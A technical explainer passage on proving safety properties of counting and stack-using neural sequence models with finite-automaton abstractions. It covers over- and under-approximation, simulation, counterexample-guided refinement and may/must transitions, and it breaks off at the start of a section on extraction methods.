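# What a Finite Automaton Can Prove About the Safety of a Neural Network That Counts or Uses a Stack

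## What is an infinite-state sequence model, and what is a finite abstraction of one?

A neural sequence model is a neural network that reads its input one symbol at a time, such as the words of a text or the commands sent to a controller. Its answer depends on everything it has read so far, and because inputs can be arbitrarily long, no test set covers them all. Someone who wants a guarantee about such a network can look for a simpler machine that behaves like it and check that machine instead. The usual choice is a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that also reads its input one symbol at a time, then accepts or rejects it. Researchers have extracted finite automata from trained networks since at least the 1990s, and checking whether an automaton has a given property is routine.

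Some networks keep a running count or a stack (a list in which the last item added is the first to come off). No finite automaton matches such a network on inputs of every length, so a proof about the automaton is a proof about a different machine. It takes some care to work out how much of that proof also applies to the network.

### Networks and automata as state machines

An alphabet is a finite, non-empty set of letters, and a word is a finite sequence of them. These definitions are standard and appear in the lecture notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024). A language is any set of words.

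A recurrent neural network (RNN) holds a vector of numbers, its state, and updates that vector after each letter. Three ingredients turn it into a machine that accepts or rejects words:

- an initial vector $h_0$;
- a transition function $g$, which takes the current state and the next letter to the next state, $h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t)$;
- an acceptance function $f$, which maps the final state to yes or no.

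The language of the network is the set of words for which the answer is yes. In practice $f$ often compares a score with a threshold. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the example of a spam filter whose language is the set of emails that score at least $\theta$, where the user picks $\theta$. The language can also be the set of inputs on which the network gives a worrying output, since "accepting" a word only means answering yes.

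A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has the same parts: a set of states $Q$, an initial state $q_0$, a transition function $\delta$ from a state and a letter to a state, and a set $F$ of accepting states. Its set of states is finite, whereas a network's state is a vector of real numbers, and the network may reach infinitely many such vectors. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) therefore treat an RNN with an acceptance function as a deterministic state machine that may be infinite.

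The properties to be verified are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. *Reactive Safety* (2011) defines a safety property over infinite runs as one where every violating run has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the property. ("Every request eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because the answer could still come after any finite beginning.) We can therefore specify a safety property by its set of bad finite words, as *The Coarsest Precongruences Respecting Safety and Liveness Properties* (2010) does. For a network that can output "unsafe", the bad words are those on which it does so, and verifying safety means showing that the language of bad words is empty.

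Checking whether a DFA accepts any word, known as the emptiness problem, is a graph search. The search starts at $q_0$ and follows transitions until it reaches an accepting state or runs out of new states, so for a DFA with $k$ states it visits at most $k$. Bollig shows that no algorithm can decide emptiness for every RNN with rational weights, ReLU units (which compute $\max(0,x)$) and a sigmoid output. The proof builds an RNN whose state vector tracks the probabilities of a probabilistic finite automaton, a machine that chooses its next state at random and for which emptiness was already known to be undecidable. The lack of a general algorithm explains why people use abstractions. However, the result assumes exact arithmetic and covers the whole class of networks, so a particular network may still be easy to verify.

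### Why no finite automaton recognises $a^n b^n$

The standard example of a language that needs counting is $a^n b^n$, whose strings are some number of $a$'s followed by the same number of $b$'s. It contains $ab$ and $aaabbb$ but not $aab$.

Suppose a DFA with $k$ states recognised this language. There are more prefixes in the list $a, aa, aaa, \ldots, a^{k+1}$ than states, so two of them, $a^i$ and $a^j$ with $i < j$, lead to the same state. If $b^i$ is appended to both, the DFA reads the same letters from the same state, so it accepts both words or rejects both. But $a^i b^i$ is in the language and $a^j b^i$ is not, so the DFA is wrong about one of them. This argument works for every $k$, so no DFA recognises the language, which requires a separate state for each prefix $a^n$.

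The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from 1957, generalises this reasoning. Two prefixes are distinguishable if some continuation puts one of the resulting words in the language and leaves the other out. A finite automaton recognises a language exactly when grouping indistinguishable prefixes together gives finitely many groups, and the smallest DFA has one state for each group. Languages that finite automata recognise are called regular. From here on, an infinite-state model means a sequence model that must distinguish infinitely many input histories.

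A finite automaton can recognize $a^n b^n$ if it is given one unbounded counter. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) describe such a machine in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*. It has three states, "reading $a$'s", "reading $b$'s" and "rejected". The counter goes up on each $a$ and down on each $b$. An $a$ after a $b$ moves the machine permanently to "rejected", and the machine accepts if it ends in "reading $b$'s" with the counter at zero. A finite automaton with one counter that it can raise, lower and compare with zero is called a one-counter automaton.

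### Brackets and depth

Balanced brackets are closer to real inputs, since program code and nested data formats contain them. With a single type of bracket, one counter is still enough. It adds 1 for each opening bracket and subtracts 1 for each closing bracket, and the word is balanced if the running sum never falls below zero and ends at zero (Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2019, *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*). The Myhill–Nerode argument still applies, with opening brackets in place of the $a$'s.

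The depth of a word is the highest value that the running sum reaches. A thousand repetitions of "()" have length 2,000 and depth 1, while a thousand opening brackets followed by a thousand closing ones have the same length but depth 1,000. Depth, rather than length, causes the difficulty for a finite automaton. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) studies bracket languages with a cap $m$ on the depth, partly because human sentences rarely nest more than three levels deep. These capped languages are all regular. With one bracket type, a DFA needs one state for each depth from 0 to $m$ and one more for rejected words. When $m = 1$, the language is $(ab)^*$, any number of repetitions of $ab$, with $a$ as the opening bracket.

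Brackets of two types are harder to check, because a machine has to store the order of the open brackets as well as their number. After "([" the next closing bracket must be "]", and after "[(" it must be ")", although the counts are identical. Storing the order takes a stack. A machine with a finite set of states and one unbounded stack is a pushdown automaton, and its depth is the height of the stack. Capping the depth at $m$ again makes the language regular, but the DFA is much larger, because every sequence of up to $m$ open brackets needs its own state. For two bracket types that makes $2^{m+1}-1$ states, plus the reject state. At a cap of 20, the DFA for one bracket type has 22 states and the DFA for two types has 2,097,152.

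Some networks do these tasks exactly, with no cap. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) uses "golden networks" for $a^n b^n$ and for brackets of one type and of two types. At every step, these networks' predicted probabilities for the next symbol match those of the true grammar.

### How an LSTM counts

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is an RNN whose design happens to suit counting very well. Besides its output vector $h_t$ it keeps a vector of memory cells $c_t$, and it updates each cell by the rule

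$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde{c}_t.$$

Here $f_t$ is the forget gate, which sets how much of the old value survives, and $i_t$ is the input gate, which sets how much of the new candidate value $\tilde{c}_t$ comes in. The network computes all three from the current letter and its previous output. The gates lie between 0 and 1 because they pass through a sigmoid function, and the candidate lies between −1 and 1 because it passes through a tanh. When the weights are large, these functions saturate, meaning that they sit at the ends of their ranges for all practical purposes. The update rule then reduces to a small set of instructions:

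| Forget gate $f_t$ | Input gate $i_t$ | Candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ | Effect on the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1 | add 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | subtract 1 |
| 1 | 0 | any | keep the value |
| 0 | 0 | any | reset to 0 |

To handle $a^n b^n$, the network sets the candidate to +1 on $a$ and to −1 on $b$. On $aabb$, the cell takes the values 1, 2, 1, 0. The rule does not cap the value, so the cell holds $n$ after reading $a^n$, for every $n$.

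Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, made this precise by multiplying all the weights by a factor $N$ and letting $N$ go to infinity, which drives every gate to exactly 0 or 1. Each letter can then extend the range of a cell's possible values by one in each direction. A cell that starts at 0 therefore has at most $2n+1$ possible values after $n$ letters, and the number of configurations of $k$ cells grows like $n^k$. *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (2020) calls the limiting network saturated and treats it as a reasonable approximation to practical networks, although trained networks don't fully saturate and their counts drift once the numbers get large.

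The network also has to read its counter. It reads the cell $c_t$ through $h_t = o_t\, g(c_t)$, where $o_t$ is a third gate and $g$ is either tanh or the identity. Comparing the cell with zero is easy with either function. A saturated LSTM can also test a threshold directly, such as whether the count is at most 5, whereas the classical counter machine can only test for zero, as *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (2020) points out. In exact arithmetic, the choice of $g$ doesn't affect these tests, because tanh preserves order. In floating-point arithmetic it matters, because tanh(19) and tanh(20) differ by less than $10^{-16}$, so the identity works much better for a network that must react at 20.

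### Why a GRU does not count without limit

The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, looks like a slimmed-down LSTM, and practitioners often treat the two as interchangeable. For counting they are quite different. The GRU's update is

$$h_t = z_t\, h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t)\, \tilde{h}_t,$$

with a gate $z_t$ between 0 and 1 and a candidate $\tilde{h}_t$ between −1 and 1. One gate does the work of two. Keeping the old value in full means $z_t = 1$, which shuts out the new one, so the GRU cannot add a fixed amount to what it already has. The new state is a weighted average of two numbers between −1 and 1 and never leaves that interval. Weiss and colleagues note that an LSTM loses its unbounded counter too if one ties its gates together in this way.

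A bounded interval still contains infinitely many real numbers, so with unlimited precision the GRU could store a count in its state. Setting $z_t = \tfrac12$ and $\tilde{h}_t = 1$ halves the distance to 1 at every letter, so the state after $n$ letters is $1 - 2^{-n}$, which is different for each $n$. But in 32-bit floating point, the state rounds to exactly 1 after about 25 letters and stays there. A smaller step only delays this. Counting down is also a problem, because no setting of the gate doubles the distance again. In the same arithmetic, an LSTM cell that goes up in steps of 1 can count into the millions. It too has only finitely many states on real hardware, as *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) proves for recurrent networks in general.

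In Merrill's limit, GRUs and simple RNNs with tanh units recognise exactly the regular languages. This restriction comes from the squashing function. Weiss and colleagues find that a simple RNN can count indefinitely if its tanh is replaced with a ReLU, which has no upper bound.

### Transformers have no fixed-size state

A recurrent network encodes its whole history in a vector of fixed length. This is still true of recent designs such as the LSTM descendant in *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), whose memory size does not depend on the length of the input. A fixed number of cells can still take infinitely many values, as the LSTM counter shows. Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, instead store two vectors, a key and a value, for each earlier symbol at each layer, and use all of them to process each new symbol. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*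 (2026) defines the state after $t$ symbols as the full collection of these pairs and gives its size as $t \cdot 2 \cdot d \cdot n_{\text{layers}} \cdot b$ bits, for vectors of $d$ numbers at $b$ bits each. With 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 16 bits per number, each additional symbol adds half a megabyte.

One can still describe a transformer as a state machine, but the natural state is the entire prefix. The transition function appends a letter, and the acceptance function runs the network on the result. This description gives every transformer infinitely many states, whether or not it counts, and doesn't show which prefixes the network treats alike. Some designs fall in between, such as the one in *Key-Value Means* (2026), which compresses older key-value pairs into a block whose size can stay fixed or grow with the input's length, for instance as its square root.

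### Finite abstraction

A finite abstraction of a network is a finite-state machine that stands in for it. The common way to build one is to divide the network's state space into finitely many blocks and treat each block as a single state. Weiss and colleagues describe an early version of this method by Omlin and Giles (1996). It starts with the network's initial vector and the block that contains it. From that vector, it feeds the network each letter separately, notes which block the new vector lands in, and adds a transition to that block. Whenever a new block appears, the method repeats these steps from the vector that first reached it. That vector also determines whether the block is accepting. The procedure stops when no new blocks appear, and the result is a DFA.

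*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) takes another route. It rewrites the attention step of a one-layer transformer as an exactly equivalent RNN, then approximates that RNN with a weighted finite automaton, which gives each word a number instead of a yes or no.

Any finite abstraction of an infinite-state model is approximate. The model distinguishes infinitely many histories, but the abstraction has finitely many states, so at least two histories that the model distinguishes must share a state. The abstraction can follow a single representative of the histories that share a state, as Omlin and Giles did, or it can allow every move that any of them could make, in which case it is no longer deterministic. It can also leave out the deeper histories.

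### A running example

For example, a very small network could have an alphabet of two letters, $u$ for up and $d$ for down. It keeps a count that starts at 0. Each $u$ adds 1, and each $d$ subtracts 1, except that a count of 0 stays at 0. The network emits "unsafe" whenever the count is 20 or more. On the word $uudddu$, the count runs 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 1.

One ReLU unit is enough to build it. Take

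$$h_0 = 0, \qquad h_t = \max(0,\; h_{t-1} + w(x_t)), \qquad w(u) = 1,\; w(d) = -1,$$

and let the acceptance function answer "unsafe" when $h_t \ge 20$. The maximum with 0 supplies the floor. The shortest unsafe word is $u^{20}$, twenty $u$'s in a row, since each letter raises the count by at most 1. The network therefore violates the safety property "never emit unsafe", and $u^{20}$ is a witness, a concrete input on which the violation happens.

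The Myhill–Nerode test shows that this model is infinite-state. For any two prefixes $u^i$ and $u^j$ with $i < j$, appending the same run of $u$'s or $d$'s to both can bring the smaller count to exactly 19 and the larger to at least 20, so the network emits "unsafe" only on the second word. No DFA can therefore predict the network's current output on every word. However, a DFA with 21 states can record whether the network has *ever* emitted "unsafe", using one state for each count from 0 to 19 and one more that it never leaves. This DFA is enough to find the violation, but building it requires knowing to follow the count as far as 20.

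Now suppose a smaller abstraction has a separate block for each count from 0 to 9 and one block for all counts of 10 or more. The single-representative method represents the top block by the first count to reach it, which is 10. That count is not unsafe, so the method labels the block "safe", and the DFA has no unsafe state. A $d$ from 10 leads to 9, so the DFA also goes to 9 after $u^{15}d$, when the true count is 14. A search of this DFA would show that the property holds. A truncation, which is an automaton that tracks the counts 0 to 10 and omits all higher counts, would give the same result.

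A safe variant adds 2 on $u$, subtracts 2 on $d$ (again leaving 0 at 0), and emits "unsafe" only when the count is exactly 21.

| | Unsafe network | Safe variant |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of $u$ | adds 1 | adds 2 |
| Effect of $d$ | subtracts 1, leaves 0 at 0 | subtracts 2, leaves 0 at 0 |
| Emits "unsafe" at | 20 or more | exactly 21 |
| Shortest unsafe word | $u^{20}$ | none |

The count in the safe variant is always even, so it never equals 21, but it keeps growing and takes the network through infinitely many states (0, 2, 4 and so on). Its unsafe language is nevertheless empty, so a DFA with a single rejecting state recognises it. Nowak and colleagues distinguish a network's dynamics, meaning how its states change, from what an observer can read off them. In the safe variant, an observer who could see the count would need infinitely many states to predict it, while one who sees only the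 "unsafe" output needs just one. No finite number of test words, however, would prove to the second observer that one state is enough.

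## In which direction may an abstraction err if a safety proof is to carry over to the network?

A finite abstraction of an infinite-state network always gets something about the network wrong. A safety proof still carries over if the abstraction errs only by adding behaviours, because a proof that none of the abstraction's behaviours is bad then covers everything the network can do. If the abstraction omits some of the network's behaviours, the proof doesn't cover them, and some of them may be bad.

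### Two transfer rules

Let $L(N)$ be the language of the network, $L(A)$ the language of the abstraction and $B$ a set of bad words. The network is safe if it accepts no word in $B$. In the running example every accepted word is bad, so safety means that $L(N)$ is empty. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a smaller $B$, in which a network should recognise valid XML documents and a word is bad if some opening tag has no matching closing tag anywhere after it. A finite automaton can recognise these bad words, although it cannot recognise valid XML.

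The over-approximation rule is for abstractions that allow everything the network does:

$$\text{if } L(N) \subseteq L(A) \text{ and } L(A) \cap B = \emptyset, \text{ then } L(N) \cap B = \emptyset.$$

If the network $N$ accepted a bad word $w$, the abstraction $A$ would accept $w$ too, because $L(A)$ contains $L(N)$. But $A$ accepts no bad words, so $N$ accepts none either.

The under-approximation rule is for abstractions that allow only things the network does:

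$$\text{if } L(A) \subseteq L(N) \text{ and } w \in L(A) \cap B, \text{ then } w \in L(N) \cap B.$$

This holds because every word in $L(A)$ is also in $L(N)$.

Neither proof depends on length, depth or the number of states, so the over-approximation rule gives safety on all words. The hard part is establishing the inclusion. The converse of each rule is false, because a bad word in an over-approximation may be one of the added words, and an under-approximation without bad words may have omitted the network's bad words.

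| What we know about $A$ | $A$ accepts no bad word | $A$ accepts a bad word |
|---|---|---|
| $L(N) \subseteq L(A)$ | the network is safe | undecided |
| $L(A) \subseteq L(N)$ | undecided | the network is unsafe |
| neither inclusion | undecided | undecided |

In *Abstraction for Falsification*, Ball, Kupferman and Yorsh distinguish two meanings of "sound". An abstraction is sound for verification if the properties that hold of it also hold of the system. It is sound for falsification if the errors in it also exist in the system. An abstraction can be sound for falsification without being sound for verification.

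A result on the right of the table's bottom row can still be useful, because anyone who has a suspicious word can check it by running the network on it. Khmelnitsky and colleagues do this with every counterexample that their automaton produces. There is no equally easy way to check the claim that there are no bad words.

### Simulation

Nobody can establish $L(N) \subseteq L(A)$ by going through infinitely many words. The standard method compares the two machines one step at a time. A simulation is a relation $R$ between the network's state vectors and the abstraction's states that meets three conditions:

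- $R$ pairs the initial vector $h_0$ with an initial state of $A$.
- Whenever $R$ pairs $h$ with $a$, and a letter $x$ takes the network from $h$ to $h'$, the abstraction has a transition on $x$ from $a$ to some state $a'$ that $R$ pairs with $h'$.
- Whenever $R$ pairs $h$ with $a$ and the network accepts at $h$, the state $a$ is accepting.

The abstraction may be nondeterministic, with several transitions on the same letter from the same state. It accepts a word if at least one run on that word ends in an accepting state.

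A simulation implies the inclusion. Take any word $x_1 \ldots x_n$ that the network accepts, and let $h_0, \ldots, h_n$ be the vectors the network passes through as it reads the word. The abstraction has an initial state $a_0$ paired with $h_0$. By the step condition, it can move from $a_0$ to a state $a_1$ paired with $h_1$, then to a state $a_2$ paired with $h_2$, and so on up to $a_n$. Since the network accepts at $h_n$, the state $a_n$ is accepting, so the abstraction accepts the word.

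Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, use the special case in which a function maps each concrete state to exactly one abstract state. Their definition requires a transition between two abstract states whenever some concrete state in the first can step to a concrete state in the second. The abstraction with only these transitions is the most accurate one for that function. Adding more transitions makes it less accurate but keeps it sound. Building the most accurate abstraction often takes too much computation, so Clarke, Grumberg and Long compute a somewhat larger one directly from the program text. Their programs have variables with finite ranges (one circuit has more than $10^{1300}$ reachable states), but the argument above also holds for infinitely many states.

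The general theory is older. *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) presented a unified approach to program analysis, in which the analysis runs a program on abstract values instead of concrete ones. The map $\alpha$ takes concrete values to abstract ones, and $\gamma$ takes an abstract value to the set of concrete values it represents. For example, $\gamma$ takes "8 or more" to $\{8, 9, 10, \ldots\}$. An abstract step is sound if its result covers every concrete value that the real step could produce, which is the step condition of a simulation in another notation. The paper also gave finite methods for cases where the exact computation would never end. A counter is such a case, since its set of reachable counts grows from $\{0\}$ to $\{0,1\}$ to $\{0,1,2\}$ and so on without end.

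### Three abstractions cut at a count of 8

The unsafe network from the running example counts in steps of 1 and emits "unsafe" when the count is 20 or more. The three abstractions below have one state for each count from 0 to 7 and differ only in how they handle counts of 8 or more.

The truncation has a state for 8 but no transition on $u$ from it, so it has no run on any word deeper than 8. None of its states is unsafe, so a search finds no violation and returns the verdict "safe", which is false for the network. The truncation is an under-approximation because each of its runs is also a run of the network. Any violation found in it would therefore be real, but finding none shows only that the network is safe on words of depth 8 or less.

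Another option is a top state $T$ for "8 or more", with every transition that any of its counts could make. On $u$ it stays in $T$. On $d$ it can go to 7, because 8 does, or stay in $T$, because every higher count does. $T$ has to be accepting, since some of its counts are unsafe. The function that sends each count below 8 to its own state and all others to $T$ is a simulation, so the abstraction is an over-approximation. A run that enters $T$ can stay there forever, so the abstraction accepts exactly the words of depth 8 or more, including harmless ones such as $u^8 d^{100}$. The verdict is "possible danger", which is sound but imprecise, and it would be the same for a network whose count stopped at 15.

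The deterministic merge treats every count above 8 as 8. In its top state, reading $u$ leaves the state unchanged and reading $d$ leads to state 7. The single-representative method would produce this automaton from the same blocks. The automaton has no unsafe state, so the verdict is again "safe".

The merge is worse than the truncation because it also has runs that the network does not. On $u^{10}d^8$ the network's count ends at $10 - 8 = 2$, but the merge caps the count at 8 and ends at 0. If the output were "the count is exactly 2", the merge would wrongly reject $u^{10}d^8$ and wrongly accept $u^{10}d^6$, where its count is 2 but the true count is 4. Because the merge errs in both directions, neither transfer rule applies.

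| | Truncation | State $T$, "8 or more" | Deterministic merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ from the top state | no transition | stays | stays |
| $d$ from the top state | 7 | 7 or stays | 7 |
| State after $u^{10}d^8$ (true count 2) | no run | any state | 0 |
| Words accepted as "unsafe" | none | all of depth 8 or more | none |
| Verdict | safe (false) | possible danger | safe (false) |

The merge has the same transitions as the abstraction with $T$, except that it lacks the one that stays in $T$ on $d$, which is necessary for counts of 9 and more. Relabelling the merged state as "unsafe" would not be enough to repair the merge, because after $u^{22}d$ the count is 21, which is unsafe, but the merge is in state 7.

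A deterministic automaton (DFA) can still over-approximate a single output. For example, a DFA with nine states recognises the words of depth 8 or more by counting to 8 and then staying in that state. But it cannot over-approximate every output at once. A DFA gives exactly one answer per word, so if its word–answer pairs included all of the network's, it would agree with the network everywhere, which is impossible when the network is an infinite-state model. A DFA that over-approximates the "unsafe" words therefore under-approximates the words that are not unsafe.

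### Two states that cover every depth

The safe variant counts in steps of 2, with a floor at 0, and emits "unsafe" only at a count of 21. Partitioning the counts into even and odd proves it safe, because the count is never odd. Cutting off the count at a fixed depth cannot prove this, whatever the depth.

The partition gives an abstraction with two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even" because the initial count is 0. From an even count, both $u$ and $d$ lead to an even count. From an odd count, $u$ leads to an odd count, and so does $d$ unless the count is 1, which the floor takes to 0. The state "odd" therefore has transitions on $d$ to both "odd" and "even". Only "odd" is accepting, since 21 is odd. No transition leads from "even" to "odd", so no run reaches the accepting state and $L(A)$ is empty. The map from each count to its parity is a simulation, so $L(N)$ is also empty by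 the over-approximation rule. The network is therefore safe on all words at all depths.

An abstraction could instead have a separate state for every count below some $k$ and one state for "$k$ or more". If $k$ is 21 or less, the top state contains 21 and the abstraction gives an alarm. If $k$ is larger, the network can still climb to an even count in the top state. That state also contains odd counts, which the network never reaches, and the abstraction does not distinguish the two. It therefore has a run that goes up through even counts and comes down through odd ones to 21. With $k = 22$, that run reads $u^{11}d$ and ends at 21, while the network's count is 20. Dividing the counts by depth therefore fails even with a million states, although the previous abstraction succeeds with two.

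Clarke and colleagues used the same kind of abstraction on a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers. They replaced one factor and the output by their remainders modulo $m$, which works because the remainder of a sum or product depends only on the remainders of its parts. They ran the check for $m = 5, 7, 9, 11$ and $32$. No two of these share a factor, and their product is 110,880, more than the $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible outputs, so the five remainders determine the output. A separate check ruled out a multiplier that always signals overflow. The five runs took just under 30 minutes on a workstation of the time, while checking the same formulas on the original circuit was impractical.

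The parity proof depends on steps of exactly 2. A trained network might add 2.001 and subtract 1.998, and then its counts have no parity. Proving an inclusion for such weights requires more than integer arithmetic.

### Spurious counterexamples and refinement

The shortest word that the abstraction with $T$ accepts is $u^8$. The network reaches a count of 8 on this word and does not emit "unsafe", so $u^8$ is a spurious counterexample. This does not prove the network safe, because the real violation at $u^{20}$ also passes through $T$.

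Charlton and Huth list several ways to establish that an abstract counterexample is real, among them a search for a matching concrete one and a satisfiability check on the path. With a deterministic network and a known input word it is enough to run the network. If the counterexample turns out to be spurious, it contains information about where the abstraction is too coarse. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, turned this into an automatic procedure, usually known as CEGAR:

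1. Build an initial over-approximation and search it for a violation. If there is none, the system is safe.
2. Otherwise, follow the abstract path with the set of concrete states that can actually take it. If the set is non-empty all the way to the violation, the violation is real.
3. If the set runs empty, go back to the last abstract state where it still had members. Split that state so that the members are apart from the concrete states that make the next abstract step possible, and return to the search.

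On the unsafe network, the alarm at $u^8$ is false because the only count that arrives in $T$ is 8, which is safe. The procedure splits $T$ into 8 and "9 or more". The next alarm, at $u^9$, leads it to split off 9. After twelve splits the top state is "20 or more", and the next alarm, at $u^{20}$, is real.

The method worked on hardware of realistic size. Its inventors applied it to a Fujitsu multimedia processor design with about 500 registers, which two other model checkers had failed to verify. After three refinements, it found a previously unknown bug. They also proved that finding the coarsest split is NP-hard, so their tool uses a heuristic.

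*Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* proves that its procedure always terminates, but the proof relies on the concrete system being finite. Each split makes the abstract states smaller, and no state can have fewer than one member. This argument fails when there are infinitely many counts, as the safe variant shows. With the cut at 22, the spurious run is $u^{11}d$. The run reaches the top state with a count of 22, but only a count of 23 could step down to 21. Splitting the top state by parity would separate these two counts and finish the safety proof. The paper's heuristic instead separates the count that arrives from all others in the top state, so it isolates 22. The next spurious run is $u^{12}d$, which isolates 24, then $u^{13}d$ isolates 26, and so on forever.

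Jhala and McMillan found in *A Practical and Complete Approach to Predicate Refinement* that the refinement heuristics of their day often diverge on simple examples. They give a method that is complete, meaning that it is guaranteed to find a sufficient set of predicates whenever one exists. But if the available predicates can only compare the count with constants, no finite set of them is sufficient to prove the safe variant safe, because one of the resulting blocks always contains all large counts, both odd and even.

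### May and must transitions

An over-approximation can prove that a network is safe, and an under-approximation can prove that it is unsafe. A single abstraction can combine both if it has two kinds of transition. Larsen and Thomsen (1988) introduced this framework in *A modal process logic* for a different purpose, writing specifications that leave some decisions open. In *Modal Specifications*, Larsen explains that a specification has allowed transitions, which an implementation may have, and required transitions, which it must have. Every required transition is also allowed.

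For abstractions, there is a may transition from $a$ to $a'$ if at least one concrete state in $a$ can step into $a'$. There is a must transition if every concrete state in $a$ can do so. Ball and colleagues call the latter must+ and add a reversed kind, must−, which requires that every concrete state in $a'$ has a predecessor in $a$. The unsafe network with the top state $T$ has examples of all of them:

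| Transition | May | Must+ | Must− |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to $T$ on $u$ | yes | yes | no, 9 does not come from 7 |
| $T$ to $T$ on $u$ | yes | yes | no, 8 comes from 7 |
| $T$ to 7 on $d$ | yes | no, 9 goes to 8 | yes |
| $T$ to $T$ on $d$ | yes | no, 8 goes to 7 | yes |

A path made of may transitions can be spurious because each step may rely on a different concrete state. Must transitions prevent this if the must− transitions come before the must+ transitions. If a chain of must− transitions leads from $a_1$ to $a_2$, every concrete state in $a_2$ is reachable from some state in $a_1$. If a chain of must+ transitions then leads from $a_2$ to $a_3$, every concrete state in $a_2$ can also reach some state in $a_3$, so the system has a real path from $a_1$ to $a_3$. For example, $T$ goes to 7 by must− and 7 goes down to 0 by must+, so some count in $T$, namely 8, reaches 0 on $d^8$.

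The argument fails in the opposite order. The abstraction has a run on $u^{10}d^8$ that ends at 0, which enters $T$ and stays there by must+ transitions, then leaves by a must− transition. Both parts of this run are real, but they can't be joined, because the first ends with a count of 10 and the second must start from 8, the only count in $T$ that can go to 7.

A real path from the initial state into an abstract state is enough to show that a safety property is violated, provided that every concrete state in that abstract state is unsafe. Ball and colleagues note that properties about infinite runs need more, since the system must also be able to repeat the final loop. Godefroid writes in *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking For Sound Verification and Falsification* that keeping both kinds of transition lets the same abstraction prove and disprove any temporal-logic property,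 with the same amount of computation as a conservative abstraction that can only prove some of them.

Universal properties, which hold when all runs satisfy some condition, carry over from an over-approximation to the network. Safety properties are of this kind, and Clarke and colleagues proved the transfer for a whole logic of universal properties. Claims that something is possible do not carry over. Suppose that $d$ is an operator's command to step down and that a count of 0 means "off". The over-approximation has a run in which eight $d$ commands after $u^{10}$ switch the network off, but the network itself ends at 2. Proving that the operator can switch it off would require must+ transitions, and $T$ has none on $d$.

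For possibility claims, a suitable finite abstraction may also not exist. Dams and Namjoshi (2004), in *The Existence of Finite Abstractions for Branching Time Model Checking*, consider a program that starts with an arbitrary integer and raises or lowers it by 1 at each step. From every start, some run reaches a fixed target. If an abstraction with $k$ states proved this by must+ transitions, it would contain a path of fewer than $k$ steps to the target. The program would have to match that path from every start, which is impossible when the start is $k$ or more away from the target.

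If a safety property holds, there is always a finite abstraction that proves it. This abstraction has two states, one for every vector the network can reach and one for all the others. The network starts in the first state and never leaves it, and every unsafe vector is in the second. But anyone who could build this abstraction would already know whether the network is safe. A set larger than the reachable one also works, and may be easier to find, as long as the network cannot leave it and it contains no unsafe vectors. In the safe variant, the even counts are exactly the reachable ones, but the same partition would also prove safety for a network that moved in steps of 4 and reached only the multiples of 4.

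### When "accept" means "block"

Imagine a network that screens commands, with $B$ as the set of dangerous ones. If "accept" means "allow", the network is safe when it accepts nothing in $B$, and the over-approximation rule applies. If "accept" means "block", it is safe when it accepts everything in $B$, so $B \subseteq L(N)$. One can prove this with an abstraction that satisfies

$$B \subseteq L(A) \quad\text{and}\quad L(A) \subseteq L(N),$$

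which is an under-approximation of $L(N)$.

An over-approximation is unsound when safety requires the network to accept every word in a set $B$. Suppose the counting network is a guard that blocks the words it accepts. It should block $B$, the words $u^n$ with $n \ge 20$, but its threshold is mistakenly set to 25, so it lets $u^{20}$ through. The abstraction with the top state "8 or more" accepts every word of depth 8 or more, including all of $B$, so the faulty guard passes the check. The same abstraction is sound for proving that a network accepts no unsafe word. The truncation at 8 accepts nothing, so the faulty guard fails the check, but a correct guard would fail it too.

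A simulation is still useful for guards if the acceptance rule counts a word as blocked only when every run of the abstraction ends in a state whose concrete counts are all blocked. The network's real run corresponds to one of these runs, so the network blocks every such word. For a guard with the correct threshold, a top state of "20 or more" is enough. After 20 or more $u$'s, the abstraction can only be in that state, where the guard blocks every count, so the requirement holds for all $n$. For the faulty guard the proof fails, as it should, because the top state contains the count 20, which this guard does not block.

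Khmelnitsky and colleagues handle the change of direction by inverting the network's outputs, replacing the specification with its complement, and then applying the original procedure unchanged. Under either labelling, the abstraction must over-approximate the set of commands that get through.

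## What do extraction methods return when the network counts or uses a stack?

A safety proof carries over from an automaton to a network if the automaton accepts everything the network accepts. The usual extraction methods are instead designed to produce an automaton that agrees with the network on as many words as possible. There are two families of these methods: partition methods, which divide the network's state space into blocks, and query learning, which builds an automaton from the network's outputs on chosen words.

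### Cutting up the state space

Omlin and Giles's procedure follows a single vector from each block. It forms the blocks by dividing the range of each number in the state vector into $q$ equal intervals, so a vector of $d$ numbers gives $q^d$ blocks. Omlin and Giles used networks with 8 hidden values. In 2018 Weiss and colleagues tried the procedure on networks with 50 or more, where even $q = 2$ gives at least $2^{50}$ blocks, about $10^{15}$. The extraction had not finished after 1,000 seconds. The unfinished automata often had more than 60,000 states but had no run for nearly all words of length 1,000. On the words they did cover, they often agreed with the network more than 99% of the time. Weiss and colleagues suggest that each visited vector may have had its own block. In that case the automaton is a record of real runs, so it is an under-approximation.

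Clustering keeps the number of blocks small. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, describe the usual recipe:

1. Run the network on a set of words and collect its state vectors.
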